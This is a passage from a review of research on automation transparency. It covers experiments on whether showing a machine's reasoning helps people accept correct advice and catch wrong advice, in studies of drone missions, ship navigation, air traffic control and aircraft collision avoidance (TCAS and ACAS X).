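The last row is calculated from the other two using z(F) = −2c − z(H). For the low display, z(.88) is 1.175, so z(F) is 0.60 − 1.175 = −0.575, which makes F about .28. These values are approximate because H and c are averages over many people, but they match the order Tatasciore and colleagues report, with correct rejections most frequent on the low display and least frequent on the high one.

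Compared with the low display, the high display reliably increased the hit rate and the bias towards agreeing. The differences in sensitivity and correct rejections were not statistically reliable. So participants agreed more often, but there is no good evidence that they became better at telling right advice from wrong. The test for correct rejections was not very powerful because each participant saw only about ten wrong recommendations per display.

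The researchers suspected that the six-second preview and mixing the displays had weakened the benefit. In Experiment 2 they removed the preview, gave each display its own block of 50 missions and recruited 88 new students. The high display again raised the hit rate, and people made correct decisions faster with it. Correct rejections did not change reliably. Overall, sensitivity did not differ significantly across the three displays (p = .07).

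People may have to learn through practice how to use an explanation. Sensitivity did not differ between displays in participants' first blocks, but in their last blocks it was reliably higher with the high display than with the low one. However, this is one of many follow-up comparisons, and it compares different people with each other.

### When more agreement does harm

The importance of a shift towards agreeing depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Applying the rates from Experiment 1 to 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, gives these averages:

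| | Low display | High display | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70.4 | 73.6 | +3.2 |
| Right advice rejected | 9.6 | 6.4 | −3.2 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5.7 | 6.6 | +0.9 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14.3 | 13.4 | −0.9 |
| Correct decisions in total | 84.7 | 87.0 | +2.3 |

In this task, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, because both send the worse vehicle. For every hundred decisions, the high display prevents 3.2 rejections of right advice and adds 0.9 acceptances of wrong advice, a net gain of about two correct decisions. It would do net harm if accepting wrong advice were more than about 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

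That threshold is uncertain because the loss of 0.9 is not statistically reliable, although the gain of 3.2 is. If wrong acceptances actually rose by twice as much, the threshold would fall to about 1.8. If they did not rise at all, the high display would never do harm. It is also unclear which mistake is worse in real operations. The Patriot crew that accepted a false missile warning killed two airmen, but a crew that rejected a true one might have lost its own battery.

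A bias towards agreement can be appropriate when advice is usually right. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the best bias for advice that is right 80 per cent of the time is ln(k/4)/d′, where k is how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1) and sensitivity is 1.8, the best bias is −0.77, so participants leaned too little towards agreement even when using the high display. The best bias is zero only if accepting wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice (k = 4).

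The high display did better in an earlier experiment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students with a Recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. Among the 64 who did not also see confidence ratings, the high display raised the hit rate from .85 to .91, while correct rejections barely changed, from .72 to .73. Sensitivity rose reliably from 1.79 to 2.18. On these figures the high display does no harm at any value of k, though it still does not help people catch wrong advice.

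The same 64 students had first practised without advice, and chose the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time. When given advice, they were right on about 82 per cent of missions using the low display and about 87 per cent using the high display. They also decided faster with advice. The comparison is rough, because the practice came first and lasted only 20 missions, but it suggests that unexplained advice saved these students time without making them more accurate, and that adding the explanation improved their accuracy.

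### Six experiments together

Because their 2025 results were weaker than their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the differences between the high- and low-transparency displays from six of the group's experiments, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

| Measure | Effect of the high display |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No reliable change |
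| Sensitivity | Higher |
| Bias towards agreeing | Greater |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and perceived usability | Higher |

Showing more of the reasoning therefore made people better at telling right advice from wrong overall, and they did so faster and with less effort. But the gain in sensitivity came from accepting more right advice. The pooled analysis found no reliable gain in rejecting wrong advice, yet the argument that transparency is a prerequisite for control is mainly about cases where the machine is wrong and a person has to stop it. In its two-sentence summary of the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society omits this result. It states that greater transparency improves the accuracy with which people use automation, and that letting them choose the level gives no better accuracy than a fixed setting.

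The six experiments come from one group and use the same or a very similar task, so they are not fully independent evidence. The pool also seems to leave out a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, including Loft, in which more transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite this experiment, but all four of the earlier experiments in the pool showed higher sensitivity, so it was apparently not among them.

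The researchers think the display does not help people catch mistakes because people save mental effort and do not study it closely enough to verify the advice. The design of the task may be another reason. A wrong recommendation comes with a neat chart that supports it, often with a green border around the wrong vehicle's bar, so someone who reads the chart carefully but does not compare it with the map may end up more convinced. The researchers suggest tracking people's eyes, which could show whether they ignore the chart or trust it. By contrast, the supporting information shown to Mercado and colleagues' participants was always correct, which may be why they caught more wrong plans.

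### Letting people choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments mainly to test whether people who might skim an explanation they did not ask for would read it more carefully if they had requested it. Participants chose the high display on 39 per cent of missions in Experiment 1 and 43 per cent in Experiment 2, although it did not slow them down and added little clutter. Their choices varied widely, and in Experiment 2, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for the high display and 12 always did.

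Letting participants choose the display did not produce higher sensitivity or more correct rejections than a fixed display in either experiment. Their hit rate was reliably higher than with the low display, but not higher than with the high display. In Experiment 1, participants also reported more workload when they had to choose.

Participants showed some judgment in choosing when to request the high display. In Experiment 1, they rated the missions for which they requested it as harder (5.5 out of 10) than the others (3.9). They did not request it reliably more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. But a mission's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the Recommender has made an error. Operators who request an explanation only when they feel unsure will miss its errors on missions that look easy.

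### When the machine is usually right

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the Recommender's reliability as well as its display. They divided 193 people into four groups. The Recommender was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions, and its display showed either the final scores or the full calculation. Participants had up to a minute to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The researchers counted a hit only when a participant got both right, so that participants could not score hits by agreeing blindly.

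People using the less reliable Recommender tended to reject good advice as well as bad. Showing them the full calculation removed this effect, presumably because they could see when the calculation was correct. People using the more reliable Recommender tended to accept its rare mistakes, even when shown the full calculation.

This is a version of Endsley's automation conundrum. An explanation works only if someone reads it critically, and people have less reason to do that as the system becomes more reliable. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore benefit least from a display that exposes mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which transparency did not offset the harm from time pressure or a second task, both of which are common in real control rooms.

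### Confidence ratings

One possible remedy is to show users when a recommendation needs checking. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw a label with each recommendation showing whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 60 and 90 per cent confidence, and the labels were accurate. The researchers hoped that a low rating would prompt people to study the explanation when they needed to.

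The ratings made no reliable difference overall to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, and they did not make the explanation more useful for telling right advice from wrong. Participants did use them, however. These are the figures for people with the high display, with the last two rows calculated from the others:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
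| Right advice accepted | 89% | 93% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 75% | 67% |
| Correct decisions in total | 83% | 90% |
| Correct decisions if people had always agreed | 60% | 90% |

A high confidence rating made people readier to agree, so they reliably accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. Their ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity) did not change. Human checking raised the share of correct decisions by 23 percentage points when the Recommender was only somewhat confident. When it was highly confident, checking added nothing overall, because the right advice that people rejected cancelled out the mistakes they caught. An organisation that cared only about the overall share of correct decisions could let people skip checks on highly confident advice. Those checks would still be needed if the organisation feared a rare disastrous error, although its operators would catch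 fewer of the mistakes in that advice.

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, which reports two experiments with an aid for collision problems, also found no benefit from confidence estimates. But when the instructions explained which attributes the aid used, people followed its advice more and performed better. This gives some support to the view that explanation belongs in training and briefings, before operators are under time pressure. Confidence ratings worked better in a study of aircraft icing that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many of these pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right.

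### The wider evidence

The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers a broader range of machines. They screened 1,575 articles to find their 17 studies, all published between 2000 and the start of 2021. The overall trend in favour of transparency depended on what people had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Trend with more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the machine's proposals | 6 | Better decisions, no added workload, mixed effects on speed |
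| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Moderately better awareness and performance, mostly with no added workload |
| Only watch | 6 | No clear relation |

The reviewers count better rejection of wrong advice among the benefits in the studies of proposals. They finished their search before most of the Western Australian experiments appeared, so the pooled analysis gives reason to be more cautious than they were on this point. Only five of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, so it is hard to tell whether people performed better because they understood more.

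The clearest exception comes from nuclear control rooms, where Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed operators. In the first two, they added information about individual automatic components to the operators' displays, in one case with spoken feedback. The operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported less workload. In the third, an automatic agent ran the whole plant through a cold start-up, and separate screens made the agent more transparent by listing what it had done and was doing. Those screens did not improve awareness, workload or success at the task, and the operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the new screens drew their attention away from the plant.

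In another study, airline pilots assessing suggested diversions to alternative airports also checked the proposals less when they saw more of the reasoning. Checking less may be efficient when the reasoning is sound, but it also lets wrong advice through.

Twelve of the 17 studies used participants with no expertise in the work, mostly students and local volunteers. One did not describe its participants. Of the four that van de Merwe and colleagues count as using experts, two recruited ordinary car drivers, so the only professionals were the nuclear operators and the airline pilots. The Western Australian participants were also mostly students, and those in the 2025 experiments were still improving when the sessions ended. Professionals might check an explanation more carefully because they know where such systems fail, or they might glance at it and rely on their own judgment of the situation.

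## Tests with ship navigators and air traffic controllers

Ship navigators and air traffic controllers are good subjects for testing whether professionals benefit from transparency, because they already do the work that a machine would take over. They can judge a recommended manoeuvre by comparing it with the one they would have made. In the main experiment with navigators, they understood an autonomous system better when they could see more of how it worked, but they took longer when the display included its reasoning. In the main experiment with controllers, showing more of the reasoning had no overall effect on how they responded to advice.

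### What a ship's collision-avoidance system computes

When two ships risk colliding, international rules known as COLREG often require one to give way and the other to "stand on", which means keeping its course and speed. Their duties depend on whether they are crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking. A system that navigates by itself goes through four stages:

1. It collects sensor data about its own ship and the vessels around it.
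2. It works out what kind of encounter it faces and which vessels pose a risk. One measure of risk is the closest point of approach (CPA), the shortest distance there will be between two ships if neither changes course or speed.
3. It decides whether to give way, and chooses a course and speed.
4. It carries out the manoeuvre.

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed a radar display that reveals the first three stages in reverse order. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the ship will avoid the collision, and only then how the system reached its decision.

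| Layer | What the navigator sees on or beside the radar picture |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, whether the ship will give way, and its current and next actions |
| Analysis | The most dangerous vessel in red, other relevant vessels in orange, the type of encounter, and where the ship has room to manoeuvre |
| Input | Every vessel detected, how the system has classified it, and the state of the sensors |

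In one example, the decision layer shows that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard for an oncoming vessel. The analysis layer shows that the system has also considered a second vessel that matters during the turn. If that vessel were not highlighted, an alert navigator would have a reason to check whether the system had overlooked it.

### The experiment with 34 navigators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues also tested this kind of transparency on 34 navigators, using 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The situations were either simple or complex, and counted as complex when obstacles such as a buoy or another ship limited the available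 manoeuvres.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they needed more time to understand its decisions and plans. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed the navigators down whatever the display, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on comprehension. Navigators with a fuller display could still follow the system's reasoning in difficult traffic.

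Because the participants knew the work, this is better evidence than most of the student experiments provide that transparency helps people understand a machine. It is weaker evidence about control, because the navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, and someone who understands a planned turn may still fail to notice that it is the wrong one. The researchers also kept the traffic situations manageable by allowing only one conflict at a time and leaving out bad weather and technical failures. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, calls transparency "an important prerequisite" for safe and effective supervision, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that transparency helps.

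The extra time matters more when the ships are closer together. Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, closing the gap by one nautical mile every two minutes. At six miles they are 12 minutes apart, and a navigator can easily spend another 20 seconds on the system's reasons. At half a mile they are one minute apart, and those 20 seconds would take up a third of the time left. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful about extending the approach to time-critical uses.

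### Supervising ships from the shore

The supervisor of a future ship with little or no crew may work in a remote operations centre. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) examined 100 publications on such ships, the latest from March 2025. They conclude that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when operators have the least time to read.

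They also distinguish two kinds of remote supervisor. A backup operator follows the ship's situation and decides independently whether to take over, while a passive operator waits until the system signals that it needs help. Waiting is safe only if the system detects the problem in time, and Uber's car in Tempe detected it too late.

Zhang and colleagues propose displays that estimate how overloaded the operator is and adjust their explanations to match. This might save time when it matters most. However, an overloaded operator in an emergency may need the detail that the display has removed, and she would also have to understand another automatic function.

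Regulators have written transparency into the rules for these ships. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that after a phase of gathering experience, the IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

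The text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Its main provisions for the people in charge, whether on board or ashore, are these:

- They should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it.
- They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and take control.
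- The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls.
- Where practicable, each situation should trigger only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do.
- Remote operators should be at least as qualified as international standards require of seafarers, with extra training in the systems they supervise.

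The code therefore covers authority and time as well as knowledge. Its provision on alerts would have been useful on the 737 MAX, where a single failed sensor set off several alerts. Under the code, remote operators should also help test a system in realistic conditions before it is certified. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were never tested in this way.

Two of the code's demands may conflict in practice. Software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes" and operators should have ample time, but van de Merwe and colleagues found that navigators take longer when they see the system's reasoning. The code does not specify how much time is "ample", so national authorities will have to judge it ship by ship. The amount needed may also change with the workload. Under the code, adding a second ship to a centre whose operators were approved to control one may mean the approval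 has to be reviewed.

Under the code, operators should also be "able and prepared" at all times to take over autonomous functions, although Bainbridge explained why people find it hard to stay prepared for a job they rarely do. As a further safeguard, a ship that leaves the conditions it was approved for must enter a planned fallback state that avoids harm while normal operation is restored.

### How controllers resolve conflicts

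Controllers typically have to keep cruising aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will break both limits. The controller resolves it by telling one of the pilots to change heading, altitude or speed. Conflict detection software warns the controller early, and a resolution advisory proposes an instruction, such as a turn of 10 degrees to the right.

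Many different instructions can be safe. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude and speed fly straight at each other, and each is a distance D from the point where they would meet. If one turns immediately by an angle θ and the other holds its course, the closest they will come is

CPA = 2D sin(θ/2).

Two aircraft flying at 480 knots, five minutes from meeting, each have 40 nautical miles to go. A 10-degree turn gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of 7.0 miles, and a 15-degree turn gives 10.4 miles. Both turns are safe, but one controller may prefer the smaller turn because it wastes less fuel, and another the larger one because it leaves more room for error. In the student experiments with uncrewed vehicles, by contrast, one of the two plans was always correct.

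### TAPAS and the limits of explanation

TAPAS, a European project coordinated by the Spanish air traffic research centre CRIDA, built two prototypes to find out when controllers want explanations. Staff of Spain's air navigation service tried each one in a three-day simulation, as Valle, Lema and colleagues describe in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

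The first prototype helps planners who work a day ahead to prevent too many flights from entering a sector of airspace at once. It treats every flight as an agent that can add up to 10 minutes to its ground delay at each step of the simulation. A neural network makes these choices. A simpler model, a decision tree, learns to imitate the network and lists the reasons for and against each choice, so the quality of the explanations depends on how well the tree imitates the network.

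Planners found the explanations appropriate, though sometimes obscure, and thought the tool gave them more detail than they could use at work. They expected the detail to be more useful for training and certification. They already rely on an algorithm called CASA because it solves the overloads, although it assigns delays automatically and is a "black box" to them. This is an example of people working with a system they can predict without seeing how it reaches its results. But a planner has a day to correct a mistake, and the usual consequence is a delayed flight.

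The second prototype detects conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead and proposes solutions. Because controllers have so little time, the designers did not try to explain how the software reached its decisions. They showed a table of the aircraft involved, the time left, the predicted separation and a ranked list of instructions. Controllers wanted even less:

- the flights in conflict and the time remaining,
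- the separation at the closest point,
- the best solution, with others available on request,
- when the aircraft should return to its planned route.

They also preferred to have the table on the radar screen, so they did not have to look away from the traffic. When they disagreed with a proposed instruction, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. Most said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, given the short time available and their experience.

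Valle and colleagues conclude that in this work, reliable solutions matter more than explanations. José Manuel Cordero, the project's coordinator, makes a similar point in CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, comparing the advice to chess moves. He says some moves need no explanation and others need a lot, but beyond a certain point, further explanation is too complex to add anything.

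This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers relied on questionnaires, observation and discussion. They do not report how many people took part, and they did not compare the display with a less informative one. The controllers who wanted no more explanation already had a display showing the conflict, the proposed action and the expected separation. They had little use for explainability, meaning reasons for the software's choice, but they mostly asked for transparency about the situation and the machine's next action.

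The trials also included malfunctions while the software was implementing solutions by itself. The controllers noticed every malfunction and took over. Valle and colleagues expected this because the participants were well trained. However, the controllers worried that years of only monitoring would erode the skills they had just used.

### MAHALO and the controller's own way of working

MAHALO, another European project, tested transparency and "conformance", or how closely advice matches the controller's own way of solving a conflict. The project's paper *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses the two to define four kinds of machine. "Confusing AI" does the right thing for reasons the controller cannot see, while "Peculiar AI" does something strange for reasons she understands. The scheme treats a familiar solution as right and an unfamiliar one as strange, although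 an unfamiliar solution may well be better.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Two were excluded because of faulty data. The remaining 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden had an average of 21 and 17 years' experience, respectively. They first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a simulated system that handled routine traffic and advised them on conflicts. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination of two scenarios, three kinds of advice and three displays.

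The advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions ("personal"), those of the participants as a group ("group"), or a calculation that did not use their preferences ("optimised"). The simplest display showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added a sentence explaining the solution and its target separation. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust it slightly or replace it with another instruction. In Sweden they could also reject it outright.

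Transparency had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, responses tended to be less favourable with more information. Understanding had little room to improve, because many controllers rated it close to the maximum even with the simplest display.

The kind of advice did matter, but inconsistently:

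| Site and scenario | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|
| Italy, first scenario | Optimised |
| Italy, second scenario | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first scenario | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, second scenario | Personal and group |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. That conclusion seems stronger than these results allow, since Italian controllers in the first scenario preferred the optimised advice to advice meant to match their own solutions. The personalised advice may have matched those solutions poorly. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so they based the advice on patterns in six repetitions of each conflict. Most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time.

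Controllers' preferred separation was more informative. The optimised advice aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers at each site into two groups by how close their usual separation was to this target. In the second Italian scenario with the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer group left the target separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles.

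Seven measures, three displays and two scenarios at each site give 84 possible comparisons between the closer and farther groups. Eleven were significant, while chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favoured the controllers who were closer to the advice. The pattern is probably real, though the measures overlap and each group had only seven or nine people.

These results suggest why the experiment found no effect of transparency. When the display states the target separation, a controller can easily compare it with her own preference. She then has more reason to accept the advice if the two match and more reason to change it if they differ, and these responses may cancel out in the average. Westin and colleagues argue that designers should therefore aim for informed decisions rather than acceptance. A controller who sees that the advice targets a separation of 10.5 miles and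 reduces the turn to get 7 has more control than one who accepts it without knowing the target. But the experiment did not measure whether the changes made the traffic safer or more efficient, or whether controllers caught faulty advice.

### When experts reject sound advice

Experts may also reject advice that they would once have given themselves. In MUFASA, an earlier project that Westin and colleagues summarise, 16 controllers received their own past solutions disguised as advice from a machine. They accepted these more often than other advice and responded to them faster, but still sometimes rejected them.

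Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, examining whether the cause was inconsistency, a bias against machines, or the way the display presented the advice. The MAHALO data make inconsistency plausible, since a controller who solves the same conflict differently from week to week may disagree with her own earlier solution, whether it seems to come from a person or a machine.

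Westin and colleagues suggest that personalised systems may need less transparency. This would save time, but advice modelled on a controller's habits is a poor check on those habits. If she tends to leave too little room when aircraft cross at a shallow angle, a system that copies her would make the same mistake, and she would find its advice easy to accept. Transparency is most useful when the system proposes a solution the controller would not have thought of, because she then has to work out quickly whether it is better than her own or wrong.

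For this purpose, a solution's expected outcome may be more helpful than the reasoning behind it. The TAPAS controllers valued seeing a solution's effects more than explanations. In ARTIMATION, a related European project described in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2025), displays showed controllers the solution alone, a map of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, or a step-by-step account. The controllers preferred the solution alone because of time pressure. They thought the explanations would be useful in initial training, and wanted them hidden but available during real work. Their view of training fits the finding in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that explaining an aid beforehand helped in a simplified version of collision avoidance at sea.

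Transparency did help some professionals, including the navigators and the nuclear operators in the first two experiments reported in Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. The navigators had to work out what a system would do with a whole ship, whereas the MAHALO controllers could read the proposed heading from a single line and mostly felt they understood it. The navigators may therefore have benefited more because their simplest display left more unexplained.

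### Drones near airports

Controllers have far less experience to fall back on when they supervise drones. Drone traffic may become so dense that nobody could direct each aircraft by hand, so software will plan the routes and a person will supervise. Zou and Borst, at Delft University of Technology, studied what this supervisor would need to see near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. They distinguish three kinds of transparency:

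| Kind | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | The solution, its purpose and its expected outcome | The new route and how close it will pass to a landing aircraft |
| Domain | The limits that bind both people and software | The area a drone can reach on its remaining battery |
| Engineering | How the algorithm found the solution | The routes it explored and the cost of each |

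The domain information lets a supervisor check the route herself. If the route leaves the area within battery range, she knows it is wrong without studying the algorithm.

Zou and Borst asked 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts from Europe and China to rate 20 pieces of information. In the main example, a drone carrying medical supplies between two hospitals has to cross the path of an aircraft that is about to land. The participants considered transparency essential, especially when the automation fails. In normal operation, they generally preferred operational to engineering information. Because this was a survey, it shows what people expect to find useful. In simulations, the TAPAS controllers thought they would not need everything on their display, and the ARTIMATION controllers preferred the simplest display.

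An earlier Delft experiment did measure understanding. Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, showed ten people how an algorithm rerouted aircraft. With more transparency, they understood its decisions better and felt that they did. Starting from the system's goal helped them more with questions about its strategy, while starting from the physical details helped them more with predicting its choices. But the traffic was static, so the participants could study the display without the situation changing.

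Supervisors may thus want engineering information most when they have the least time to use it. If the route planner fails while an aircraft is landing, the supervisor first has to keep the drone away from the aircraft. Zou and Borst's design lets her do that by closing part of the airspace to drones, before anyone knows why the planner failed.

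## Aircraft collision avoidance by optimised tables

Air traffic controllers are supposed to keep aircraft apart. If they fail, a system on board tells the pilots to climb or descend, and pilots are expected to obey it even when a controller tells them otherwise. For decades this system has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its commands in a large table of numbers that a computer has optimised. In simulations the table performs better overall than the rules, but nobody can work out the reasons for a command by reading it.

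### The rules of TCAS II

The US Congress required an onboard system after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how TCAS works. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to find their distance, bearing and altitude, and then goes through these steps:

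1. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will then be.
2. If both figures are small, it alerts the crew. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") tells them to look out and get ready. A resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", tells them what to do.
3. To choose between up and down, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent. It assumes that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of g, and it picks the direction that gives more separation.
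4. It picks the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation.
5. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that they do not send both aircraft the same way.

According to FAA slides from 2024, the traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and the resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before it.

An engineer can follow and challenge each of these steps. But the full specification also contains many rules of thumb that compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who don't respond in the standard way. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop both systems, found this logic so complex that it was difficult to revise.

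The rules also contained an assumption that failed over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. One crew received a TCAS command to climb, but a controller had told them to descend, and they descended. The other crew followed their TCAS command to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected that one crew was not complying and reversed its command to the other. Engineers could read the rules, but the weakness still reached service. Version 7.1 of the software later improved the reversal logic.

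### How ACAS X computes its table

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a calculation that engineers run before the aircraft ever flies:

1. They divide encounters into as many as 10 million states. A state records the two aircraft's relative position and their velocities.
2. They build a probabilistic model of what happens next in each state after each possible command. The model allows for pilots who respond sooner or later than the standard 5 seconds.
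3. They assign costs. A near mid-air collision costs a great deal and an alert costs a little. Reversing a command or demanding a steeper climb costs extra.
4. A computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision and finds the command with the lowest expected cost in every state. This method is called dynamic programming.
5. In flight, the system estimates once a second which states the aircraft are probably in, consults the table and issues the best command, which is often none.

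The fourth step repeats one formula:

Jₙ(s) = minₐ [c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₙ₋₁(s′)]

Here Jₙ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with n steps left, c(a) is the cost of command a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the command leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. When no steps are left, J₀(s) is the cost of a collision if the aircraft have collided and zero otherwise.

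In a toy version, altitude is divided into blocks, and the aircraft collide if they share a block when time runs out. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and each step with an alert carries a penalty of 10. Without an alert, the aircraft keeps its relative altitude with probability 0.6 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.2 each. After a "climb" command, it rises one block with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the pilot fails to respond and the aircraft stays where it is.

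| Steps left | Position relative to the intruder | Cost of waiting | Cost of "climb" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same altitude | 60 | 20 | Climb |
| 1 | One block above | 20 | 10 | Climb |
| 1 | Two blocks above | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 2 | Same altitude | 16 | 21 | Wait |

The last row uses the best costs from the rows above it. Waiting costs 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 16, because drifting down one block is as good as drifting up one. Climbing costs 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 21. So the toy system waits because this saves one alert, even though it raises the chance of a collision from 1 to 6 per cent. If an alert cost 2 instead of 10, waiting would cost 8 and climbing 5, and the system would alert at once. People decide how many alerts a collision is worth, and anyone can read that decision in the list of costs.

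In 2012 the real calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

### Fewer collisions and fewer alerts

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that ACAS X cut the simulated risk of collision by 47 per cent compared with TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. They also give the safety gain as 54 per cent, apparently by mistake, since that is the share of TCAS's risk that remained.

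The number of alerts depended heavily on the type of encounter:

| Simulated encounter | Alerts from TCAS | Alerts from ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft passing 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

These are all normal, legal manoeuvres, so most such alerts are a nuisance. The alerts also reduce safety, because some operators turned off TCAS's resolution advisories on parallel approaches to avoid the interruptions. ACAS X did worse than TCAS on these approaches.

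Later European figures show a smaller improvement. *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives a risk ratio of 4.9 per cent for TCAS II version 7.1 and 4 per cent for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. This reduces an already very low risk by about 18 per cent, provided pilots follow the commands promptly. The early figure may still be correct, because the two comparisons used different software versions, but 18 per cent is the better guide to what an airline gains today.

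The table can also produce commands that are easier to follow. In one simulated encounter, two aircraft were due to pass 500 feet apart. TCAS instructed the crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then two seconds later to climb, and seven seconds after that to level off. ACAS X issued a single command, "Do not descend", and the crew probably did not intend to descend anyway. The developers chose this example, so it may make their system look better than it is. Still, the TCAS commands could have confused a pilot, even though an engineer could easily read the rules that produced them.

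### What stands in for reasons

Each number in the table is an average over everything that might happen next. In the toy example, the only reason the system waits is that 16 is less than 21. In the real table, Kochenderfer and colleagues write, the possible paths outnumber the particles in the universe. An engineer can repeat the calculation but cannot turn its result into a short chain of reasons like TCAS's five steps.

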